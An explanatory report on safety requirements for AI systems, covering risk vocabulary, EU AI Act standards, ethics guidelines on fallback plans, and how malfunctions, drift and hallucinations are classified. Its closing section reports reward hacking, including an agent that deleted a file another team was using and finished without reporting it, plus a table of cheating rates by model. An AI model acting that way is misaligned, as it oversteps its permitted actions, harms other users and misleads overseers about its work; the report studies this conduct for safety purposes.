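# Preparing AI Systems for Malfunctions and Hazardous Situations: Safety Requirements in Ethics Guidelines and Standards

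## Basic safety terms and the kinds of document that set requirements

Safety requirements for AI systems oblige or advise the people who build and run them to prepare for things going wrong. Most call for developers to look for dangers before release, a safe fallback for when the system can no longer do its job, a way for a person to step in, and a report of what happened. They apply to systems ranging from driverless cars and factory robots to software that ranks hospital patients by urgency, and to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products. Most of the documents that set these requirements date from the late 2010s or later, but their vocabulary comes from older industries such as machinery, railways and aviation.

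### From a hazard to an injury

A driverless cart carries pallets around a warehouse and weighs half a tonne when loaded. Its moving mass is a *hazard*, which means a potential source of harm. The hazard is present every working day but usually hurts nobody. When a worker steps into the aisle in front of the cart, the worker is in a *hazardous situation*, which means a circumstance that exposes people or things to a hazard. The cart's computer commands the brake, but the brake does not engage, and the cart breaks the worker's leg. The broken leg is the *harm*, which means injury or damage to people, property or the environment.

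Suppose the brake did not engage because a solder joint on its control board had cracked months earlier. The crack is a *fault*, a defect in the system. It had no effect while the two edges still touched. When they separated, the brake lost a function it needed, and that loss is a *failure*. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure, for example if a program contains a wrong line that no input ever reaches. A failure can also cause no harm if the aisle happens to be empty. Accidents can happen without a fault, too. If the cart's camera software cannot recognise a crouching person, the cart drives on even though nothing has broken. Engineers call this limitation a *functional insufficiency*.

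*Risk* is the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Suppose the cart's brake fails once in 10,000 hours of driving, somebody is in its path 1% of the time, and half of those people cannot jump clear. Multiplying these figures gives one broken leg in two million hours. A company with 1,000 carts, each running 5,000 hours a year, should then expect two or three broken legs a year. If the company fits a pressure-sensitive bumper that triggers a second brake and prevents nine out of ten of these injuries, the expected figure drops to one every four years. The risk that remains after protective measures is the *residual risk*. This calculation assumes that the two brakes do not fail for the same reason, which is a bigger assumption than it seems. A lower speed limit would reduce severity instead, since a slow cart is more likely to bruise a leg than to break it.

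ISO/IEC Guide 51, a reference text for people who write standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), an essay on safety vocabulary, cites this definition. Under it, a safe system can still carry some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable because the definition doesn't specify it.

AI documents mostly keep these terms but broaden the meaning of "harm". The draft European standard on AI risk management, whose opening pages appear in iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, applies the same two-part notion of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin does harm in this sense, even though it physically injures nobody. The draft covers damage to property or the environment only where it can affect people's health, safety or rights. Older safety standards rarely address harms to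 rights, and it is much less obvious how to grade the severity of an unfair rejection than that of a broken leg.

All of this concerns safety rather than security. Zhao borrows the distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, for whom safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system. Security work therefore starts from attackers and what they might want, while safety work starts from hazards and failures. Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both, and Zhao complains that engineers who write "*anquan* risk" in a review document leave the reader to guess which kind of analysis they mean.

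Safety and security affect each other. Someone who breaks into the cart's software and disables the brake has breached its security, and the broken leg that results is a safety accident. In Zhao's example, the makers of a driverless car argue that they have a countermeasure for every hazard they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and changes the threshold at which the car perceives objects. The makers' argument fails, and a reviewer who checked only their list of hazards would not have seen why. Safety features such as remote diagnostic ports and emergency maintenance passwords can also give attackers a way in.

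### Four kinds of document

A sentence such as "the system should have a fallback plan" has very different force depending on where it stands.

A safety requirement in an ethics guideline is advice. Governments, companies and professional associations write these guidelines, usually as a set of principles with some questions for developers to ask themselves. No authority can fine anyone for ignoring a guideline. Guidelines can still have influence when legislators borrow their wording or customers write them into contracts, but this influence is indirect and hard to measure.

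In a law, a safety requirement is a duty. The most relevant law here is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which puts its main safety duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, as biometric identification and hiring are. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to define a safety component as one that serves to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, "or the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers" them. The legislators wanted to narrow the category, and they state in the explanatory text that functions meant only for convenience or user assistance are not safety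 functions. However, the wording of the second half of the definition still covers a convenience feature if its failure could hurt people.

The Act sets aims and mostly leaves the method to harmonised standards, a type of document specific to EU law. The Commission requests these from the European standards organisations, which for AI are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. The two work closely together and are known jointly as CEN-CENELEC. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021, and its experts come from industry, universities and civil society through the national standards bodies. The Commission does not draft the text, but it sends observers, reviews the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

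That citation gives a provider who follows the standard a presumption of conformity. As the European Commission explains, it is then up to the public authorities to disprove conformity. A provider may meet the law in some other way, but must then show this with its own evidence. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption covers only the articles in that map.

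The remaining kind is the ordinary voluntary standard, along with the technical reports that standards bodies also publish. Three international publishers matter here:

- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, covers most fields of industry and has national standards bodies as its members.
- IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, does the same for electrical and electronic technology.
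- IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that also publishes standards.

ISO and IEC run a joint AI committee, SC 42. According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, the committee had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was preparing 48 more. These standards are voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or a law refers to them.

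The EU did not simply adopt the existing international documents. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the main reason is that these documents tend to manage risks to the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act is about risks to individuals. A bank with a credit-scoring model, for example, could control its risk of bad loans very well and do nothing about the risk of wrongly refusing someone a loan. The same mismatch ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI management standard. The Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

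The JRC points out that documents containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, because they have no requirements to conform to. Technical reports are an example. JTC 21 is preparing one as a guide to its own standards, and the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the report as informative, with neither guidance nor requirements. Technical specifications rank between reports and full standards. They can contain requirements, but with less consensus behind them than full standards have. SC 42's series on functional safety and AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 22440, consists of technical specifications, and Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026.

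The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It is voluntary, like a guideline, but the Commission has endorsed it, and providers of general-purpose models can rely on it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. It gives no presumption of conformity. No harmonised standard exists for such models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its author keeps up to date.

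### Where the AI Act and its standards stand

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, human oversight and robustness, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament and Council cited the late arrival of standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among their reasons.

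If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly.

The Act applies only indirectly to some industries. Cars, aircraft and trains have their own safety laws, and EU legislators are to add requirements like the Act's to those laws later. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group. The warehouse cart is machinery, so its maker will look for the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to add them there in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

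So far the Commission has cited one harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect when it was cited on 14 October. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management, the subject of the Act's Article 17. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements. The Commission has not yet cited a standard for risk management or robustness.

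The risk management standard is the further along of the two. It is numbered prEN 18228, where "pr" marks a draft, and it went out to public enquiry on 7 May 2026. National bodies collect comments at this stage, and the comment period varied by country. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments from 10 May to 9 July, while the German notice, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), lists 11 September to 11 November. iTeh's catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft's cover carries a warning that the text may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard.

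The robustness standard is well behind. It should set out how providers can make a system withstand errors and faults, so it matters as much as any other standard for malfunctions. JTC 21 first planned to cover robustness together with accuracy in the second of two parts of a "trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229, but has since split the framework into five parts. Part 1, on logging, went to enquiry in May 2026, and a draft of Part 3, on human oversight, followed by September. Robustness is now Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for that project and lists no draft.

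DIN's project record for *AI Risk Management* gives a start date of April 2024, so the risk management standard took about 25 months to reach enquiry. As a rough estimate, the robustness part would reach enquiry in September 2028 at the same speed, after both of the new dates for high-risk systems. It will probably take less time, since the drafters presumably have text from the abandoned joint part to build on. But even at twice the speed, it would reach enquiry only in August 2027, leaving four months for the remaining steps before the first date.

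The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but CEN-CENELEC missed both that deadline and a later one. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes what its technical boards called exceptional measures, adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well at enquiry could skip the formal vote. Skipping the vote would save months, but comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version, so a first edition may be published with mistakes that reviewers have already pointed out.

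Standards are also criticised for a lack of openness. They are commercial publications, and DIN sells the risk management draft for €173.40 and up. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that a campaign group, Corporate Europe Observatory, complained to the Ombudsman about how the AI standards are developed, and that on 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency.

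A duty begins to apply even if the standard for it is not ready. The Commission can adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules to replace a missing standard, and the European Parliament and Council have told it to provide some form of support in time. Without such support, each provider will have to decide what robustness requires and justify that decision to the authorities.

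## What ethics guidelines say about malfunctions and fallback plans

Among the best-known AI ethics guidelines, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) deal with malfunctions most directly. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people appointed by the Commission in 2018, wrote them. One of the group's seven requirements is "technical robustness and safety", which includes a part titled "fallback plan and general safety". A *fallback* is what a system does, or hands over to, when it can no longer perform its task safely.

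### Two fallbacks and a list of questions

The High-Level Expert Group on AI names two possible fallbacks. The system can switch from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one, or it can ask for a human operator before it continues. Both examples go back to the group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018).

Suppose a hospital has software that uses a statistical procedure, learned from past cases, to rank emergency patients by urgency. Nobody wrote down its ranking rule, and it may go badly wrong on an unusual patient. If it receives an implausible blood pressure reading, it could fall back on a fixed protocol that doctors wrote, which puts anyone with chest pain or trouble breathing first. The protocol is cruder, but staff can check it line by line. Alternatively, the software could leave the patient unranked and call a nurse.

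Neither option suits every system. Asking a person works only if the system can safely wait. A warehouse cart can stop in the aisle for ten minutes until a supervisor comes, but a car at motorway speed cannot wait for help. Switching to rules requires rules that are good enough for the job, and engineers use machine learning for tasks such as recognising pedestrians largely because nobody managed to write such rules. The expert group meant the two fallbacks as examples, so they need not cover every case, but a developer whose system can use neither gets little help in finding a third.

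The draft also called for a mechanism that shuts the system down safely and lets it resume after a forced shutdown, for example after an attack.

The 2019 guidelines end with a list of questions for developers. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, an online guide to ethics documents, reprints the ones about fallbacks. Developers should estimate what would happen if the system gave wrong results, became unavailable or produced socially unacceptable results, such as discrimination. They should also check whether they defined thresholds and set up governance procedures "to trigger alternative/fallback plans", and whether they defined and tested those plans.

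These last questions are probably the most useful part of the guidelines for an engineer. A threshold is a measured value that triggers the fallback, such as three implausible readings within a minute. Without one, somebody has to notice the problem and decide on the spot whether it is serious enough to act on. Testing matters because a fallback runs rarely, and usually when something else has already gone wrong, so faults in an untested fallback may go unnoticed until it is needed.

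The High-Level Expert Group on AI tested the list from June to December 2019, using questionnaires and fifty in-depth interviews at selected companies, and then rewrote it as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Its fallback question covers "tested failsafe fallback plans" for errors of any origin, along with governance procedures to trigger them. (A *fail-safe* system is designed to enter a safe state when it fails, even if it has to stop performing its function.) The question still mentions testing but no longer includes the word "thresholds".

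A separate question covers a procedure for handling results with a low confidence score, which many models attach to an output to indicate how likely it is to be correct. This only partly replaces the lost threshold. A model can give a wrong output a high score, particularly when the input is unlike anything in its training data, and a model that has crashed gives no score. The 2019 question was broader because a developer could set a threshold on anything measurable, including temperature, response time or the number of complaints.

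The 2020 list also includes questions about whether the developer planned a duplicate or parallel system, AI-based or conventional, and whether they graded the possible consequences of faults and misuse by how critical these are for safety. It still has a question from 2019 about a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation.

The list is a self-assessment tool, and a company can answer "yes" to every question without recording any numbers. The draft had warned that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes", but PANELFIT's *Checklist*, guidance from an EU-funded project on data protection, turned the 2019 questions into statements with a box beside each. Because PANELFIT adapted this older version, its users still have to tick a box to confirm that they defined thresholds.

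### Guidelines outside the EU

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its principles a month after the EU guidelines appeared. Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the two texts and found no major difference, except that the EU one was clearer and more detailed. The extra detail mattered for malfunctions, because the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) only required systems to work properly under normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. The OECD did not add a sentence about what should happen if they don't until 2024.

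The new sentence calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. These are all actions that people take. The principle does not cover what the system itself should do in the seconds or hours before anyone intervenes, which is the purpose of a fallback. A later section discusses the problems raised by the duty to override and stop a system.

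An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to follow it. According to *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's AI website, 47 jurisdictions have endorsed the updated principles, so the sentence reaches far more governments than the EU guidelines do.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Under its safety principle, everyone involved should avoid, prevent and eliminate unwanted harms throughout a system's life. This differs from safety in the engineering sense, which allows for some residual risk. The principle does not call for a fallback plan, although UNESCO does want systems that may threaten human rights to be tested broadly before release.

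UNESCO also wants a person to make the final decision in matters of life and death, and wherever the consequences are hard to reverse. This rule is understandable for medical or military systems, but it fits poorly with automatic emergency braking, where waiting for a person to decide is the main danger.

Japan's guidelines come closer to the EU's on this point. *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (2024), from the country's communications and economy ministries, recommends that each business decide in advance how it will respond if the safety of its system is in danger, so that it can act quickly. Developers should set requirements for how the system performs in both expected and unexpected surroundings, and for limiting the damage if, for example, a connected robot gets out of control. Each business should also appoint a person responsible for its accountability, whose main job is to answer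 to customers and others affected. The guidelines do not specify who may trigger the emergency response.

The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) describes the Japanese guidelines as a "living document", and the ministries have revised them twice. Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) reports that version 1.2 came out on 31 March 2026. In slides from earlier that month, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), the ministries explain that AI agents and "physical AI", such as robots, had spread and that more AI risks had turned into incidents.

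South Korea's government announced national AI ethics principles in August 2026. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* summarises the seven principles, which include safety, reliability and accountability. Under these principles, developers should manage risks and set performance standards that suit the system's purpose. They should allow people to intervene when necessary and make clear who is responsible for what.

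China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, lists risks and gives countermeasures for each. This version added preventing loss of control to the framework's guiding principles.

The table compares the other texts on four points. The Japanese row refers to version 1.0, and the Korean row is based on the newspaper's summary.

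| Text | Fallback | Threshold for starting it | Test of the fallback | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Yes, with two examples | Yes | Yes | Asks who the "human in control" is |
| EU assessment list, 2020 | Yes | Only a procedure for low confidence | Yes | Asks about training for overseers |
| OECD, revised 2024 | No, but override and repair | No | No | Accountability according to role |
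| UNESCO, 2021 | Not in its safety principle | No | No, but tests of the system | A person or legal entity |
| Japan, 2024 | Responses decided in advance | No | No | Yes, one in each business |
| South Korea, 2026 | No, but human intervention | No | No | Responsibilities assigned among those involved |

### What surveys of guidelines have counted

The best-known survey of AI ethics guidelines is *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They searched the web, collected 84 ethics documents from companies, governments and other organisations, and sorted the contents into eleven broad principles. One of these, non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm), appeared in 60 of the documents, and no principle appeared in all 84.

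In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) compared fewer documents, 22 major guidelines, and used finer categories to record which issues each one mentioned. Safety and cybersecurity, which share a category in his table, appeared in about three quarters of them.

Both results show that avoiding harm is a common theme, but they provide very little information about malfunctions. Jobin and colleagues' category covers safety, security, prevention and bodily integrity, so a company's one-line promise to "do no harm" counts as much as the EU expert group's pages of questions. In Hagendorff's table, a guideline concerned only with hackers gets the same mark as one concerned only with brake failure. Neither survey has a category for fallbacks, thresholds or tests. The table above suggests that far fewer than 60 of the 84 guidelines would set thresholds, though six texts are too few to estimate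 a proportion. Both surveys also predate the UNESCO, Japanese and Korean texts.

A count of documents also cannot show what developers do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether an older code of ethics, from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, influences decisions about software. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers short stories, each with an ethical decision to make. They told some participants to consider the code and did not tell others, and found no effect on the decisions. The experiment used imagined situations and a general code, so it is only indirect evidence about AI guidelines, but it suggests that giving people a good document is not enough by itself to change their decisions.

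### Turning one sentence into a specification

The draft by the High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for protective measures that enable "a fall-back plan in case of problems". To implement this, an engineer would also need to know which system it applies to, what counts as a problem, how fast the fallback must start, what state it should lead to, and how to demonstrate that it works.

Take the warehouse cart again, with a top speed of 2 metres per second. One possible problem is that its camera stops delivering images. The engineer might write:

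*If the camera delivers no valid image for 0.2 seconds, the cart shall cut its drive power, brake to a standstill within 1.5 metres and stay there until a person resets it.*

The figures are invented, but they depend on each other. If the brakes slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 1 metre to stop from top speed:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre

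The cart travels another 0.4 metres during the 0.2 seconds before the brakes engage, for a total stopping distance of 1.4 metres. If the designers allowed 2 seconds instead, perhaps to avoid stopping for every flicker of the camera, the cart would travel 5 metres before stopping. Both designs satisfy the expert group's sentence, but only the first would keep a worker 3 metres ahead safe.

An engineer can also test this requirement by covering the lens while a fully loaded cart drives at top speed and measuring where the cart stops. A cart that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Passing all 300 is therefore decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, as long as the trials resemble what happens in the warehouse. The guidelines leave the developer to decide whether 1% is low enough.

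This specification covers only one kind of problem. If the camera delivers perfect images but the software fails to recognise a crouching person in them, the trigger never fires. The cart would need another sign of trouble, such as a conflicting reading from a second sensor.

For the hospital software, almost every answer changes. The relevant timescale is minutes rather than fractions of a second. A sensible trigger might be missing data, or nurses overruling the software far more often than usual. The largest difference is the state the fallback should lead to. Stopping is usually safe for the cart, but if the hospital software switches itself off, patients keep arriving and somebody still has to prioritize them. The fallback therefore includes a written protocol and enough nurses who remember how to use it, and the right test is a drill on a busy shift.

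### Are the principles too vague?

*Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the fullest case that guidelines are too vague to act on. Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, which are just as broad. Mittelstadt argues that medicine can work with broad principles because it has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share a common aim, the health of the patient, and have duties to that patient, while AI developers mostly answer to an employer. Over its long history, the medical profession has worked out what good conduct means in particular cases. It has proven methods for turning principles into practice. It also has licensing boards and courts that can punish doctors who ignore those principles.

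He also thinks that agreement on principles can hide disagreement about what they mean. For example, a warehouse owner and a safety inspector could both endorse "a fall-back plan in case of problems" but disagree about whether a plan that causes ten false stops an hour is acceptable, and the principle would not support either side.

The Korean principles drew similar criticism as soon as they came out. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told The Korea Times that they are a broad declaration of values and that nobody faces sanctions for ignoring them. An unnamed industry official said that companies have to do these things anyway and expected little practical impact. The official may be right that companies already comply, but the text contains no measurable requirement, so it's hard to see how anyone could check. Before the 2026 revision, advisers to the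 Japanese ministries similarly wanted concrete examples of risks and countermeasures, so that businesses could work out effective measures.

Defenders of general guidelines reply that the detail belongs elsewhere. In its draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI called for a tailored approach, acknowledging that a system that recommends songs and one that recommends medical treatment need different handling. The Japanese ministries put their guiding principles in the main text and the advice on implementation in an appendix. UNESCO asks governments to develop international standards with measurable and testable levels of safety. Korea's government plans case-based guidance and checklists for individual sectors. Despite his criticism, Choi also thinks that industries and companies should write the concrete rules.

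The cart and the hospital software support this reply. A general guideline that required a response within 0.2 seconds would be pointless for the hospital software and too slow for some machines. It would also go out of date. Older industries similarly put broad aims in the law and figures in the standards.

However, the reply depends on somebody writing the detailed documents, and for AI this has gone slowly. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, noted that the EU had deliberately left the AI Act's requirements open-ended, and predicted that the gap in standards would be difficult to fill. More than two years later, the European standard on robustness, the natural place for requirements on fallbacks, has no published draft. IEEE 7009, a voluntary standard on fail-safe design, fills part of the gap.

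The Korean checklists may not fill this gap either, since the government describes them as "self-guided", so companies will presumably assess themselves. The EU's experience with such lists is not very encouraging. After a five-month trial and fifty interviews, the expert group's question about fallback plans became less precise about triggers.

Guidelines could demand more without prescribing figures that suit only some systems. They could ask every developer to record what triggers the fallback, the time limit, the state the fallback leads to and the test results, and to show this record to someone outside the company. The 2019 list covered part of this with its questions on thresholds and testing, but a developer who answered "no" to both faced no consequences.

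## What counts as a malfunction in a system that learned its behaviour

The warehouse cart's fallback starts when camera images stop arriving, but not when the software fails to recognise a crouching person. A *malfunction* is a departure from the behaviour intended in a system's design, so whether the failure to recognise someone counts as one depends on what "intended" means. It can refer to the system's purpose (carry pallets without hurting anyone) or to the specification the engineers wrote. These two meanings usually lead to the same conclusion for a brake, but often don't for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

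### Random failures and systematic faults

Safety engineers traditionally sort the causes of malfunctions into two groups. *Random hardware failures* come from wear, heat, vibration and similar stresses. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer that has tested thousands of them can estimate how often they fail. If a relay in the cart's brake circuit fails once per million hours, a company with 1,000 carts that each run 5,000 hours a year should expect five such failures a year, and can fix each one by replacing the relay.

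A *systematic fault* is a mistake in the design, the program or the manufacturing process that causes a failure whenever the same conditions occur. Suppose the cart's program counts the milliseconds since start-up in a 32-bit number. The counter overflows after 2³² milliseconds, or about 49.7 days, and the program then ignores the next brake command. A company that restarts its carts every night will never see this failure, but if it leaves them on, every cart will fail after the same time running, including any replacements. The fault has no failure rate of its own, because the number of failures depends on how often the conditions arise. Correcting the code removes the fault permanently.

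A vision model in a car fits neither group well. Its developers show it many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) trace many of the new risks of AI to this difference from conventional software, which follows fixed rules that somebody programmed. The model might miss a pedestrian in a carnival costume with wide cardboard wings even though the camera and the computer work perfectly and the code carries out the model's calculations correctly.

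The miss resembles a systematic fault, since the same picture produces it in every car that runs the model, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developers can retrain the model with pictures of costumes, which may make it worse at something else. It can also be hard to tell what counts as "the same conditions". Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians because of noise in the image. A model this sensitive can miss a person in one frame and find the same person in the next. These misses look random to an observer even if the model always gives the same result for the same picture.

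Missing the person with the cardboard wings may not breach the specification either. Engineers can't describe every possible pedestrian in pixels, but they can set a target, such as detecting 99.9% of the pedestrians in a set of test pictures. A model that exactly meets this target still misses one pedestrian in a thousand.

### How the car industry divided the problem

The car industry has dealt with this by writing separate documents, three of which matter here. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers systematic faults and random hardware faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). ISO 21448 (2022) covers functional insufficiencies, a subject engineers call the "safety of the intended functionality". The newest, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the other two to AI.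 "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full standard.

The same collision can fall under different documents depending on its cause:

- If a worn component in the camera blanks the picture, the cause is a random hardware failure, and ISO 26262 applies.
- If a programming error discards every picture taken while the headlights switch to full beam, the cause is a systematic fault, and ISO 26262 applies again.
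- If the model receives a good picture and does not recognise the person in the costume, nothing has malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262. The cause is a functional insufficiency that the unusual clothing exposed, and ISO 21448 applies.

ISO/PAS 8800 keeps this division. For malfunctions, it adapts the relevant clauses of ISO 26262, and for insufficiencies, it extends ISO 21448 with a causal model, a scheme for tracing a wrong output back to its source. Developers use this model to derive safety requirements and choose countermeasures. In the costume case, they would presumably check whether the training pictures included costumes, whether anyone had listed carnivals among the situations the car would meet, and why the tests didn't reveal the gap. A long clause covers datasets, including how to analyse them for safety and maintain them.

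*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) checks which standards cover five known limitations of neural networks. ISO 26262 covers none of them, while ISO 21448 covers three, including generalisation. Generalisation is how well a model performs on inputs that differ from its training data.

ISO 21448 is also limited to functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings, such as emergency braking. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, which is outside ISO 21448 but within ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes a similar case, a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. If this model is badly wrong in an unusual cold spell although nothing has broken, then of the three documents, only ISO/PAS 8800 clearly covers the problem.

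However, ISO acknowledges that the new document cannot set detailed requirements for an acceptably low residual risk, because AI has too many uses and the technology changes too fast. Each project therefore has to build its own argument that its AI is safe. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also criticises the document for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as an error rate. According to the paper, no such translation exists for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and ask the driver to take over in others. If so, the developers of the pedestrian model know that they should reduce the number of pedestrians it misses, but they don't know what number would be acceptable.

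### Drift, falsehoods and cheating

The car industry designed its categories for vehicles, but they are the most developed ones available, so they are worth trying on other systems.

Suppose that two years after the hospital installs its software for ranking emergency patients, a walk-in clinic opens next door and takes most of the minor injuries. The patients who still come to the hospital are older and sicker, and the software ranks them less well than before. Engineers call this *drift*: the data a model receives in use move away from the data it learned from. Drift looks like wear because performance declines with time. But the model has not changed at all, and it would have ranked these patients just as badly on its first day. (If the hospital's blood pressure monitors had slowly lost their calibration, the rankings might decline in the same way, but then the cause would be an ordinary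 hardware fault in the monitors.)

Drift is therefore best described as a functional insufficiency that was always there and was exposed by a change in the world. The developer is responsible for continuing to check for it. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on measures during operation, which covers collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining, revalidating and re-approving the model. Poretschkin and colleagues similarly treat "control of dynamics" as a separate risk area for several qualities, including fairness and transparency. A hospital that never checks its rankings against patients' later outcomes has a procedural gap that closely resembles a classical systematic fault.

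Language models present a different difficulty because they state falsehoods as fluently as facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One gave a mathematical term, another an investment fund and the third a kind of group purchase, and all three were wrong. Such invented statements are called *hallucinations*.

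Kalai and colleagues prove that hallucinations arise even when the training data contains no errors. Early in its training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. If a birthday appears only once in the training data, the model has no pattern from which to learn it reliably, although it has learned what a birthday looks like. In a simplified setting, the share of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

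Later training can reduce the problem, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything, got more than three quarters wrong, and still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

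A hallucination is a malfunction if "intended" refers to the system's purpose. OpenAI, for example, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. But the hardware, code and data can all be free of defects, so "functional insufficiency" again fits better. Hallucinations are also hard to classify as random or systematic. Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Hallucinations therefore occur at some rate, as relay failures do, even though no part wears out.

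The hardest case is an AI agent that reaches its goal by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

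This example comes from the security company Gray Swan, which began publishing its test results in December 2026 as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, repeated each variant five times and counted the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Some of the results, which Faisal reports in part, are:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
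|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

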